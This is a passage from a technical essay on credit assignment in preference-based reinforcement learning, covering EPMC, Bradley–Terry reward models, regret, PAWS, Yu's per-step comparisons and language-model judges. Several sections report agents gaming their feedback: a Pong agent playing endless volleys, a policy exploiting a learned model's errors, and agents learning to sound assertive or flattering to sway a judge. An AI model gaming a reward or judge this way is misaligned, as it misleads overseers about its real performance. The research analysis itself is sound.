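If the judge reported the exact difference between two returns, averaging the reports would give the difference in expected return, and the learner would choose action 1. With coarser grades, the learner could still choose action 2. Suppose the judge can only say "slightly better" (1 point), "better" (2) or "much better" (3). Action 2 would then have a positive average score against action 1, at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. For the learner to choose action 1, a large loss would have to count more than nine times as much as a small win, so someone would again have to assign a number to how bad a disaster is.

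EPMC's numeric rule uses the ratio of two returns, which is less reliable than their difference because an average of ratios is not the ratio of the averages. Suppose a safe action always earns 10 and a gamble earns 1 or 21 with equal probability, so the gamble averages 11. If the agent makes this choice at the start of the run, exact graded feedback gives the gamble an average entry of 0.1, which is correct. But the safe action's entry averages (10/1 + 10/21)/2 − 1 = 4.24, so the agent chooses the safe action even though it earns less on average.

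Even a learner that receives numeric rewards can choose the action that wins more often but earns less on average. In Yu's tests of his example, GRPO chose action 2 in all 20 trials when it divided rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In a group with four runs of each action and no bad outcome, the standard deviation is 0.5, and each run with action 2 gets a credit of +1. One bad outcome raises the standard deviation to 6.8, so the four runs with action 2 get an average credit of only −0.31. The division removes most of the information about how bad the outcome was.

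Another solution is to have the judge compare batches of runs, as the method BSAD does. If the judge compares ten runs of each action by average return, action 2 wins only when none of its runs goes wrong, which happens 35% of the time. Action 1 therefore wins most comparisons, but the judge has to watch 20 runs for each one.

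## Learning a reward for each step from the same comparisons

EPMC turns each verdict into preferences between actions, but only in states that both runs visited. Most later methods instead use the verdicts to fit a reward model, a function that gives every step a number. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent using these numbers as rewards.

The aim is for preferred runs to have higher totals. Writing r̂(s, a) for the fitted reward of taking action *a* in state *s*, the total of a run τ is

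R̂(τ) = r̂(s₀, a₀) + r̂(s₁, a₁) + …

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two totals into the probability of a verdict:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[R̂(τ₁) − R̂(τ₂)]))

The probability is 50% when the totals are equal. A lead of 1 raises it to 73% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that this is similar to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

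Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the actual verdicts as probable as possible, or equivalently minimizing

loss = −Σ log P(winner ≻ loser), summed over all verdicts

To see what one verdict does to one step, suppose the step (s, a) occurs n⁺ times in the winning run and n⁻ times in the losing run. Raising r̂(s, a) by a small amount increases the winner's lead by n⁺ − n⁻ times that amount, so the gradient is

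∂loss/∂r̂(s, a) = −(1 − P)(n⁺ − n⁻)

Here P is the probability the model gave to the verdict. The learner moves each reward against its gradient, which raises the rewards of steps that occur more often in the winner and lowers the rewards of steps that occur more often in the loser. The change is large when the verdict was unexpected, and it is zero for a step that occurs equally often in both runs. The formula doesn't account for how important a step was, so every step that occurs once in the winner and never in the loser gets the same increase.

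### The detour with a reward model

The simplest reward model has one number per state. In the example with states S, A and B, both runs visit S, A, B and the goal once, so the rewards for those states cancel. D, E and F occur only in run 2. If all rewards start at zero, P is 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the verdict lowers D, E and F to −0.05 each. EPMC could not do this. From A, the direct route now has a total reward of 0 and the detour −0.15, so the agent chooses correctly after one verdict.

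The learned rewards can reach their true values if the judge errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. With a difference of three steps, run 1 then wins 95% of the time, and repeated verdicts bring D, E and F to about −1 each.

With one number for each state and action, nothing cancels, because the runs take different actions in S, A and B. After one verdict, each of run 1's three steps has a reward of 0.05 and each of run 2's six steps has −0.05, so the irrelevant choices in S and B get the same credit as the choice in A. But the agent adds up the rewards that follow each choice. In A, the direct action leads the detour by 0.25, because the detour also includes the negative rewards in D, E and F. In S, run 1's action leads by only 0.10, and this lead averages out over more pairs of runs.

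A reward model also handles the case where the numeric rule failed, in which the direct step from A to B has a true reward of −5 and the judge correctly prefers the detour by 1. If the model learns one reward per state, the rewards for D, E and F rise until they add up to about 1, and the agent takes the detour. However, each of these states then has a learned reward of about 0.33, although the true reward for passing through it is −1. If the agent could walk in circles between D and E, it would collect the learned reward forever.

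### Why Wirth left EPMC

Wirth switched to this approach halfway through his thesis. His experiments had suggested that EPMC's main handicap was the lack of feedback outside the overlap states, and a fitted reward function covers every state and action. It also predicts verdicts on runs the judge has never seen, so the agent can learn from those runs too. This is a considerable advantage because human verdicts are much harder to get than simulated runs.

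Wirth first tested whether such a function could learn from people, using annotated chess games. Annotators mark positions with symbols that range from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. Wirth turned these symbols into preferences between positions of the same game and fitted a chess program's evaluation function to them. A loss function with the S-shaped form of the Bradley–Terry model produced a substantially stronger player than one that penalized violated preferences linearly, but neither matched the program's original, handmade evaluation.

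The annotators seemed to be the limiting factor, since their preferences agreed with the handmade evaluation only about 70% of the time. When Wirth removed the preferences that contradicted this evaluation, both losses recovered it, even from a random tenth of the data. This shows that there was enough data, but not that the annotators were wrong wherever they disagreed with the evaluation.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, then applied the idea to whole runs. They modeled the reward of a state as a weighted sum of its features and chose weights that gave preferred runs higher totals. In the acrobot task, their method started with two comparisons and requested one more in each iteration. After 15 iterations, its median return was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for EPMC. Each step loses one point, so the agent needed about 174 fewer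 steps.

This is a large improvement from about 16 comparisons, but fitting rewards to steps may not explain all of it. Unlike EPMC, which used a table, the new method represented the acrobot's state with 300 overlapping features, so what it learned about one state also applied to similar ones.

Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted features with neural networks, and whole runs with clips of one to two seconds, which generally began in different states. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots. Nobody had written a reward for backflips, but a one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons the agent learned a good deal in most of seven games but never got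 past the first level of Q*bert.

The network can also mislead the agent when it judges unseen runs. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so it played endless volleys. This resembles the agent that circles between D and E. New comparisons would let a judge see the volleys and vote against them. Errors in the comparisons can also hurt performance. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark in which this method and a successor did well only while the simulated judge made no errors.

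### Many rewards fit the same verdicts

A verdict constrains only the difference between the two runs' total rewards. The table shows five ways to assign one reward to each state-action pair in the example. All five make run 1's total 3 higher than run 2's, so they all give the verdict a probability of 95%.

| Fitted rewards (0 where not listed) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every step | −3 | −6 | Direct |
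| −1 each for the steps from D, E and F | 0 | −3 | Direct |
| −3 for the step from A into the detour | 0 | −3 | Direct |
| −3 for run 2's action in S | 0 | −3 | Either |
| −6 for run 2's action in S, +1 each for the steps from D, E and F | 0 | −3 | Detour |

More verdicts can rule out the last two rows. Run 3 took the same actions as run 2 in S and B but went directly from A to B, and the judge preferred it to run 2. The two runs would tie under the fourth row, and run 2 would be better under the fifth.

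The first three rows agree on every comparison among the three runs and lead to the same behavior. They would differ only if the environment changed. If a passage opened from D straight to the goal, the route through D would be as short as the direct one. The two routes would then have equal total reward under the first row, but the route through D would still be 3 lower under the third. Wirth argues that rewards for single steps transfer easily to new environments because they don't depend on how the environment works. That holds for the true rewards, but not necessarily for the rewards the learner fits.

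A more dangerous ambiguity arises when all the clips have the same length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to every step's reward then changes no prediction, because both totals shift by the same amount. But the constant can change which policy is best. If the judge sees only the first three steps of run 1 and of run 2, rewards of −1 and +1 per step both predict a tie. An agent that learns +1 will take the detour, because six steps now give more reward than three.

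Comparing whole runs prevents this mistake, since +1 per step would give the longer run the higher total. Christiano and colleagues instead avoided it by making all episodes equally long and shifting the fitted rewards to an average of zero. Knox and colleagues report that the standard model performed "catastrophically poorly" in grid tasks where episodes can end early, unless they added a fix.

A perfectly consistent judge causes another problem, because the verdicts don't show how large a win or loss was. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The verdicts are the same whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the risky action is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10.

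A judge who makes mistakes can help here. With all the amounts divided by ten, a Bradley–Terry judge would prefer a win of 1.1 to the safe result 75% of the time, and a win of 0.9 only 71% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn how bad a rare disaster is, which a plain count of wins cannot show. But telling 75% from 71% would take several hundred comparisons of this one pair, and the judge's mistakes would have to follow the assumed formula closely.

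Some methods avoid fitting a reward. In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) list the ambiguity as a weakness of reward models and adjust the policy directly to make preferred runs more likely. The credit problem remains because the logarithm of a run's probability is a sum over its actions. A verdict still constrains only a sum, so run 1's actions in S, A and B all become more likely.

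### Reward collected or quality of decisions

So far we have assumed that judges respond to the reward collected during a clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead respond to how good the decisions were, as measured by regret.

The definition uses the optimal values V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a), which are the expected returns from a state, or from an action in a state, if the agent acts perfectly from then on. The advantage of an action is A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so a clip without mistakes has a regret of zero. In a deterministic environment the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

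regret = V\*(first state) − [rewards in the clip + V\*(last state)]

The two readings can rank the same pair of clips in opposite order. Knox and colleagues imagine two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. Suppose that a crash has a reward of −100, a scrape has a reward of −5, and the scrape was unavoidable.

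| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Best possible return at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

A judge who adds up rewards prefers the first clip, because nothing bad has happened yet, while one who evaluates the decisions prefers the second, as most people probably would.

Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and learning with the regret model produced policies that better served people's interests. Christiano and colleagues' experiments weakly suggest the same pattern. In the racing game Enduro, their human judges tended to favor any progress toward passing another car, even before the pass had earned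 points.

Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of comparisons judged by regret always identifies the best policies. Clips without mistakes have the lowest possible regret, so they rank highest, and together they contain every best action. Comparisons judged by summed reward don't guarantee this, as the examples of the risky action and the constant shift show.

This approach requires a stronger assumption about the judge, who has to recognize good decisions. The difference between judging decisions and judging outcomes is especially clear when luck is involved. In Yu's example, where an action wins 90% of comparisons but occasionally loses 20, a judge who knew the odds and cared about decisions would tend to prefer the other action even when the gamble paid off. A judge who saw only the outcomes would prefer the gamble in those cases. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can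 judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

For complete runs, it often makes no difference whether people judge by regret or by return. If two runs start in the same state, end in final states and involve no chance, the difference in regret equals the difference in return. Run 1 has a regret of 0 and run 2 has a regret of 3, the length of the detour. Regret and return then differ only in the values they assign to individual steps. The row of the table with −3 for the step into the detour lists the advantages, the row with −1 for every step lists the true rewards, and we can't distinguish the two rows by comparing these runs.

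*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner fits advantages but treats them as rewards. If the fit is exact, the best policy stays the same, because the best actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative one. But each advantage already accounts for an action's later consequences, so the agent could pick the action with the highest advantage in each state without further reinforcement learning.

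### Are the fitted numbers right for single steps?

A model can rank runs well and still assign the wrong rewards to their steps. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the rewards a standard model learned for a simulated task where a robot arm closes a box. Within a clip, the learned rewards were almost flat, while the true reward changed markedly.

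They attribute the flat rewards to the loss, which they say stops separating two clips once the better one is ahead. The loss actually keeps separating them, but more weakly. When the better clip leads by 3 in total reward, the gradient is about a tenth as large as at the start. We should still expect flat rewards, because in clips of 50 steps a difference of 0.06 per step is enough for a lead of 3, and each comparison gives every step in a clip the same gradient.

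Their remedy is to weight steps by how closely they resemble an expert's. For each step *t* in a clip, the method finds the most similar step in a demonstration and records the distance dₜ. The weight is

wₜ = e^(−dₜ/T) / Σ e^(−dᵤ/T)

where the sum runs over all steps *u* of the clip and the temperature T controls how unequal the weights are. The Bradley–Terry model then compares weighted sums, Σ wₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ).

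Gao and colleagues tested this on eight robot-arm tasks, with a single demonstration and five trials per setting. With 100 comparisons, the average success rate across the tasks was 62%, against 45% for the same reward model without weights. With 200 comparisons, it was 69% against 42%. Imitating the demonstration alone did poorly, so the comparisons contributed something.

There is less evidence about individual steps. In one task, Gao and colleagues measured the divergence between the distributions of fitted and true rewards, which is zero for a perfect match. It was 0.48 for the weighted model and 4.46 for the standard one. But shuffling the rewards among the steps would not change these scores, so they don't show whether each step got the right reward. In plots of a few clips from two tasks, the weighted model's rewards rose and fell with the true ones, but that is too few clips to show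 how often this happens.

Oddly, the weighting also puts most of the blame for a losing run on the steps that look most like the expert's. Suppose run 1 is the demonstration, run 2's actions in S, A and B are at a distance of 1 from it, and its steps from D, E and F are at a distance of 3. With T = 0.7, the best value in the paper's tests, the first three steps each get 32% of the weight and the other three about 2%. Because the weights always add up to 1, the model also loses the information in a run's length. Adding a constant to every step no longer changes any prediction, even when one run is twice as long as the other.

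Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, draw a different conclusion from the ambiguity. Since the verdicts constrain only the total of a segment, they use only the total. Their method fits advantages with the Bradley–Terry loss, adds them up over each segment, and trains the policy to imitate all the actions in a segment with a weight of

e^(A(segment)/λ)

where A(segment) is the summed advantage and λ controls how strongly the policy favors the best segments. With λ = 1 and the true advantages, run 1 would get a weight of 1 and run 2 a weight of 0.05.

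An experiment compared this method with a version that weights each action by its own fitted advantage. It used ten robot-arm tasks and data from four policies of different skill. A program judged the comparisons using the probability that the most skilled policy assigned to the actions in each segment. The table gives average success rates for two kinds of network.

| Comparisons | Network | Weights from whole segments | Weights from single steps |
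|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Simple | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

With 50 comparisons, the single-step version did worse than imitating all the data indiscriminately, which succeeded 46% of the time. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues fitted the advantages once, on segments of 64 steps, and then shortened only the segments used to train the policy. Success fell from 78.2% at 64 steps to 75.8% at 32, 69.9% at 16 and 64.3% at 8.

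They also checked how well each trained policy reproduced the expert's ranking of segments. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.22 with whole segments and 0.05 with single steps. Even 0.22 is low, and this tests the resulting policies rather than the fitted numbers.

The results show that the single-step values were unreliable, but whole segments may have done better partly because of averaging. Each segment came from one policy, so its actions were of similar quality. If the errors in the 64 fitted values are independent, adding the values makes the signal 64 times as large and the noise only 8 times as large. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that single-step weights would probably do better if good and bad actions alternated within a segment.

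In the detour example, run 2 contains one bad decision among several harmless ones, and the segment weight discourages all of them equally. PAWS therefore makes good use of a judgment about a whole run, but gives up on finding the step that mattered.

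## Comparing runs at each time step without a reward model

Credit assignment becomes easier if the judge makes more comparisons. In Yu's method, the judge compares two runs at several points in time instead of once, each time considering only what happened from that point on. The learner uses these comparisons directly, without fitting a reward model.

EPMC's numeric rule uses one verdict per pair of runs to estimate how the rest of one run compares with the rest of the other, assuming that every step contributes equally. Yu's judge compares the remaining parts directly, which makes the assumption unnecessary but requires many verdicts per pair.

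### The credit for four runs

The agent makes *K* runs from the same start state. At a chosen time step *t*, the judge compares every pair of runs that are still going. Let c_t(i, j) be 1 if run *i* did better than run *j* from step *t* on, −1 if it did worse, and 0 for a tie. The credit for run *i*'s action at step *t* is its average result:

credit(i, t) = Σ c_t(i, j) / (n_t − 1)

The sum covers the other runs still going, and n_t is the number still going, including run *i*. If no other run is still going, run *i* gets no credit. The learner then makes actions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. It uses the update rule of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change at once.

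We can add a fourth run to the example with states S, A and B. It takes the first action in S, the detour in A and the first action in B, and needs six steps. Runs 1 and 3 then have the same number of steps left at every time step, and so do runs 2 and 4.

| Time step | Runs 1 and 3 are in | Runs 2 and 4 are in | Steps left (1 and 3) | Steps left (2 and 4) | Credit (1 and 3) | Credit (2 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
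| 0 | S | S | 3 | 6 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 1 | A | A | 2 | 5 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 2 | B | D | 1 | 4 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 3 | Goal | E | – | 3 | – | 0 |
| 4 | Goal | F | – | 2 | – | 0 |
| 5 | Goal | B | – | 1 | – | 0 |

In A, run 1 beats runs 2 and 4 and ties with run 3, so its credit is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. The direct action correctly gets positive credit in both runs that took it. In S, runs 1 and 4 took the first action and got 2/3 and −2/3, so that action's average credit is zero, as is the second action's.

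At step 2, runs 1 and 3 get positive credit for different actions in B, only because the runs they are compared with are still in D. Neither action gains credit relative to the other, so this does no harm on average, but it adds noise.

The table requires 21 verdicts, whereas EPMC would use six. EPMC would produce the same ranking in this small batch because the direct action wins every decisive comparison and the mistaken preferences in S and B cancel out.

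The extra verdicts matter more in long runs. Suppose two robots each walk for 1,000 steps. One stumbles at step 10, and after that both walk equally well. A single verdict on the whole runs penalizes the stumbling robot's later actions, although nothing was wrong with them. A verdict on only the steps from 20 onward is a tie, so it doesn't penalize those actions. However, the judge has to disregard the stumble, which may be difficult for a person who has just watched it.

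The extra verdicts also fix a case where the numeric rule failed. When the direct step from A to B costs 5, the total cost from A onward is 6 for the direct route and 5 for the detour, and the judge correctly prefers the detour at that point.

### What the update optimizes

An ordinary policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, weights each action by its reward-to-go. Yu's Theorem 1 shows what takes the place of that number when the learner sees only comparisons. For a judge who makes no mistakes, the expected update is

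K · Σ_t E[ 1(T > t) · w_t · u_t(G_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

- T is the length of the run, and 1(T > t) is 1 if the run is still going at step *t* and 0 otherwise.
- G_t is the reward-to-go from step *t*.
- u_t(G_t) is the win rate minus the loss rate of that reward-to-go against runs of the same policy that are still going at step *t*.
- w_t is the chance that at least one opponent is still going. If each run has a probability p_t of lasting that long, w_t = 1 − (1 − p_t)^(K−1).
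- ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which to change the policy to make the action more likely.

The proof relies on the runs being independent after their shared start. Each opponent still going is therefore a random draw from the runs that last this long, so the expected average verdict against these opponents is the win rate. The credit is zero when there are no opponents, which is why the weight w_t appears.

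With eight runs, the weight is 0.99 at a step that half of all runs reach, but only 0.52 at a step that one run in ten reaches. Yu checked the formula against 400,000 simulated groups of runs in each of five random problems. The formula matched the simulations to within about two standard errors, while the same formula without the weight was off by at least 14 standard errors.

The theorem explains why the learner can compare runs that are in different states. Being in B instead of D raises the credit of any action the agent takes in B, but the agent can't make all its actions there more likely at once, so this extra credit cancels out.

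The agent still learns slowly how to recover from bad states that few runs reach. Suppose 5% of runs reach such a state at some step and lose to the other 95% whatever they do there. The best and worst actions in that state can then differ in u_t by at most 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. EPMC avoids this problem because it derives preferences only from pairs of runs that both visited the state.

In a deterministic environment, the update ranks actions by their Q-values if the agent's later actions are also fixed, since the action with the higher return then always wins. Yu also proves that the optimal policy is stable in such environments, for an agent with a separate table of action probabilities for each time step. If the agent starts trying a worse action slightly more often, the update pushes it back toward the optimal policy. If changing a single action would improve a policy, the update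 pushes toward the better action as soon as the agent starts trying it. When outcomes are random, the ranking can fail, as it did for the action that usually earns 1 but sometimes loses 20. Nobody has proved that the method converges with neural networks in random environments.

### A critic trained on the same verdicts

To reduce the noise from comparing different states, Yu trains a critic, a network that gives each state a number V(s). It learns from the same verdicts through the Bradley–Terry model, as a reward model would, but it rates states instead of steps. The critic then predicts the verdict from the two states alone:

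ĉ(s, s′) = 2 / (1 + e^(−[V(s) − V(s′)])) − 1

The learner subtracts this prediction from each verdict before averaging. If the critic rates B three points above D, it predicts a verdict of 0.905 in B's favor, and the credit for the actions in B falls from 0.667 to 0.063. In S and A, all four runs are in the same state, so the prediction is zero and the credit stays the same.

The correction leaves the expected update unchanged if the critic has trained only on earlier batches, because its prediction then depends on the states and the other runs but not on the action the agent is about to take. If the critic trained on the current batch first, its prediction would depend partly on that action's result.

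Yu also tried assigning credit with a learned model alone, without the judge's verdicts. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, this version learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps and then got steadily worse, although the model's accuracy on pairs of states did not drop. The policy had learned to exploit the model's errors about actions. Like the agent that played endless volleys in Pong, this result suggests that a learned model is safer as a correction to the judge's verdicts than as a replacement for them.

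### Results with a simulated judge

Yu tested the method in six environments: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, cart pole, acrobot, LunarLander (landing a spacecraft between two flags) and DoorKey (finding a key and opening a door in a small grid). The agent made eight runs from each start state. In these tests, a program produced the verdicts from the discounted reward-to-go. For most claims, Yu wrote down the tests and decision rules in advance and repeated each experiment ten times.

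The experiments included PPO with numeric rewards, a version of GRPO that uses the numeric reward-to-go at each step, and a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. SPO, by Swamy and colleagues, compares whole runs and spreads each run's win rate evenly over its steps. The table shows average final returns.

| Method | Learns from | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
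| PPO | Rewards | 4,488 | 1,761 | – | – |
| GRPO, per step | Rewards | 1,622 | 1,914 | 252 | −129 |
| Basic method | Comparisons | 1,481 | 1,881 | 262 | −128 |
| Method with critic | Comparisons | 2,196 | 2,114 | 258 | −86 |
| Reward model with PPO | Comparisons | 2,371 | 1,827 | 205 | −208 |
| SPO | Comparisons | 1,310 | 2,564 | 102 | −126 |

Replacing numbers with comparisons made no significant difference relative to GRPO in any of the four environments, but this does not show that the two methods are equally good. LunarLander was the only environment where the results were consistent enough to establish that the methods perform within 10% of each other.

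On HalfCheetah, PPO scored about three times as high as the basic method. Adding the critic significantly improved the basic method's result, but PPO still scored about twice as high. The comparisons probably don't cause most of this gap, since GRPO with numeric rewards was also far behind. PPO's own critic, which estimates returns, can't fully explain the gap, because the reward-model route also used PPO and reached only 2,371. In longer tests, the basic method beat PPO on LunarLander (262 against 235) and did not differ significantly from it on Hopper.

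The reward model did significantly worse than direct comparison only on LunarLander, where it explained about 70% of the comparisons, versus 99–100% on the two robots. Yu therefore advises checking how well per-step rewards explain the comparisons before relying on them. This is sensible, but the evidence comes from one environment. On acrobot, the model explained 80% of the comparisons, and its return was lower, but not significantly.

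A smaller experiment, with five repetitions, comes closest to showing how much the per-step comparisons help. Yu compared the method with a version that gives every step the result of its whole run. On HalfCheetah, whole-run comparisons produced a return of −39, meaning the agent had learned essentially nothing, while per-step comparisons produced 1,094. On LunarLander, the returns were 151 and 262, though the whole-run return varied widely. The two versions did not clearly differ on cart pole, acrobot or Hopper. Wirth tested EPMC on two of these three tasks, so those tests may have been too easy to show how much finer feedback can help.

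### The number of verdicts

Eight runs require 28 pairwise comparisons at each time step. HalfCheetah runs last 1,000 steps, so each group of eight requires 28,000 comparisons, and three million steps of training require about 10.5 million. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task.

Yu tested three ways to use fewer verdicts. The table shows the agent's final return with each one, as a fraction of its final return with the full set.

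| Verdicts used | Share of the full number | LunarLander, basic | HalfCheetah, basic | HalfCheetah, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, every tenth step | 10% | 102% | 99% | 77% |
| Each run against one other, every step | 15% | 98% | 81% | 69% |
| Each run against one other, every tenth step | 1.5% | 98% | 83% | 64% |

Without the critic, a tenth of the verdicts was enough if the judge compared all pairs of runs at the first step of each ten-step window and every action in the window shared the resulting credit. Sharing credit does little harm because reward-to-go barely changes in ten steps. Comparing each run with only one opponent instead gives each action a credit of 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0, which is a very noisy estimate of a win rate. With fewer verdicts, the critic lost its advantage on HalfCheetah, perhaps because it had too little training data.

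A tenth of 10.5 million comparisons is still about a million. A judge who ranks all eight runs at once compares 28 pairs, but would still need to make 37,500 rankings. That many is practical for a program or a language model, but not for a person.

### Wrong verdicts

The effect of the judge's mistakes depends on which pairs it gets wrong. If it gives the wrong answer 25% of the time for every pair, the average verdict for a clear difference falls from 1 to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the signal is half as strong while the noise is no smaller. If it makes mistakes only when two runs are nearly equal, clear differences keep their full weight.

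Position bias, the judge's tendency to favor the first run it sees, also leaves the expected update unchanged and only adds noise, as long as the order in which the runs are shown does not depend on the agent's actions.

Yu tested this on LunarLander, with about a quarter of the verdicts wrong in each case:

| Kind of mistake | Basic method | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Independent flips | 70 | 259 |
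| Near-ties only | 258 | 261 |
| Position bias | 250 | 263 |

The pattern fits the theory, but independent flips hurt learning more than the theory alone would suggest. Halving the signal without changing the noise should mean that learning needs about four times as much data, but instead learning collapsed. The critic prevented the collapse on LunarLander, presumably by reducing the noise. It was not always enough, since one of ten acrobot trials with the critic failed under position bias.

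*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that Bradley–Terry reward models degrade once more than 10% of labels are wrong, and proposes an alternative for that reason. Yu's comparison with a reward model used only correct labels, so it doesn't show which approach handles wrong labels better.

Human mistakes are unlikely to be uniform. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip depend on the pair, which allows for more mistakes on close calls. But some human data look worse than any of the cases above. In two datasets for a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human preferences contradicted the true reward for 60% and 55% of pairs. Random answers would contradict it only half the time. The people may have valued something the reward did not measure, in which case calling their answers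 "noise" is misleading.

### Language models as judges

Language models could supply enough judgments for this method. To find out whether they should compare runs or score them, Yu collected 2,046 text descriptions of how LunarLander runs continued from various points. Two Gemini models of different strength scored each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs directly, and ranked all the descriptions that continued from the same point.

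| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Stronger model | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

The figures show how often each format agreed with the true reward-to-go, counting ties as half right. Comparing was 7 to 10 points more accurate than scoring. The stronger model was slightly worse at scoring because it gave most descriptions one of a few scores, including a 9 for 731 of them, so half of all pairs tied.

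Part of the disagreement behind the 66% figure comes from the reward. When they ranked the descriptions, both judges always preferred a lander that survived to one that crashed. They agreed with the reward much less often when one lander came to rest and the other ran out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly. The instructions asked the judges for a lander at rest on the pad, so their answers were reasonable.

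Comparing also works better than scoring outside control tasks. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by comparing the two answers and by scoring each one. Comparisons were right 80.6% of the time and scores 60.5%, again counting ties as half right. Scores tied on 60% of the pairs. When the scores tied but one answer was better, comparison found the better one 78.5% of the time.

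But comparisons can also amplify differences that should not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the less preferred of two answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers, but in only 9% when it scored each answer separately. When two answers were equally good by design, judges that compared them called a tie at most 7% of the time.

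For an agent in training, this bias is more dangerous than position bias. The agent can't control which run the judge sees first, but it can learn to sound assertive. Because this bias depends on the agent's actions, it changes the expected update, and the agent learns to exploit it.

Repeated judging shows where verdicts are unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for that pair. The median was only 4–6%, because verdicts were nearly unanimous for many pairs and almost evenly split for a few. Verdicts were often unstable when the models' own scores for the two answers were close, where mistakes are less harmful. One model also favored the first answer in 72% of the pairs.

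Some training methods for language models already replace scores with comparisons, but they assign credit only to whole runs. *ArenaRL* (2026) ranks an agent's runs in a tournament and has the judge evaluate each pair in both orders to counter position bias. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) does something similar for long written answers to the same question. Unlike Yu's method, neither has the judge compare the runs again from later steps.

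### LunarLeft: a requirement that the reward omits

Yu also trained agents using a language model's rankings. In LunarLeft, the lander has to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement missing from the usual LunarLander reward. Yu gave the weaker Gemini model this requirement in plain language, and every 20 steps the model ranked the runs that were still going. Each training run cost about five dollars.

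In the first attempt, every agent crashed in every episode. The judge had seemed reliable in a check before training, where it preferred a landing on the left to one on the right 98% of the time. But early in training almost all comparisons are between two crashes, and the descriptions omitted speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a violent impact.

Yu added the missing details and tried again with five agents. The other rows of the table come from ten agents each. The last column counts only episodes that did not end in a crash.

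| Source of feedback | Method | Landed | Crashed | Finished on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward | PPO | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Reward with the requirement | PPO | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Perfect comparisons every 20 steps | Basic | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Language model judge | Basic | 27% | 30% | 99% |

All five agents learned to finish on the left, but on average they landed in only 27% of episodes, and another 43% ran out of time. In some of the episodes that ran out of time, the lander may have been standing on the pad with its engines on, which the judge had barely distinguished from a landing in the earlier test.

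Yu attributes most of the gap to crashes that were nearly equally bad, on which the judge was right only 53% of the time. The finding that mistakes near ties do little harm assumed that the judge gets clear differences right. Here the judge was right on only 78% of clearly different crashes, and early in training there were few other comparisons to learn from. The pilot is small, but it suggests testing a judge on the failures of an untrained agent as well as on the distinction the designer cares about.

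### SP3O: comparing segments from anywhere

Yu's runs must share a start state. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, remove this requirement and still need no reward model. One round of their method works as follows:

1. The agent makes several runs with its current policy and cuts them into segments of *L* steps.
2. The learner pairs segments at random, including segments that began in different states.
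3. The judge compares each pair many times, 50 in the robot experiments.
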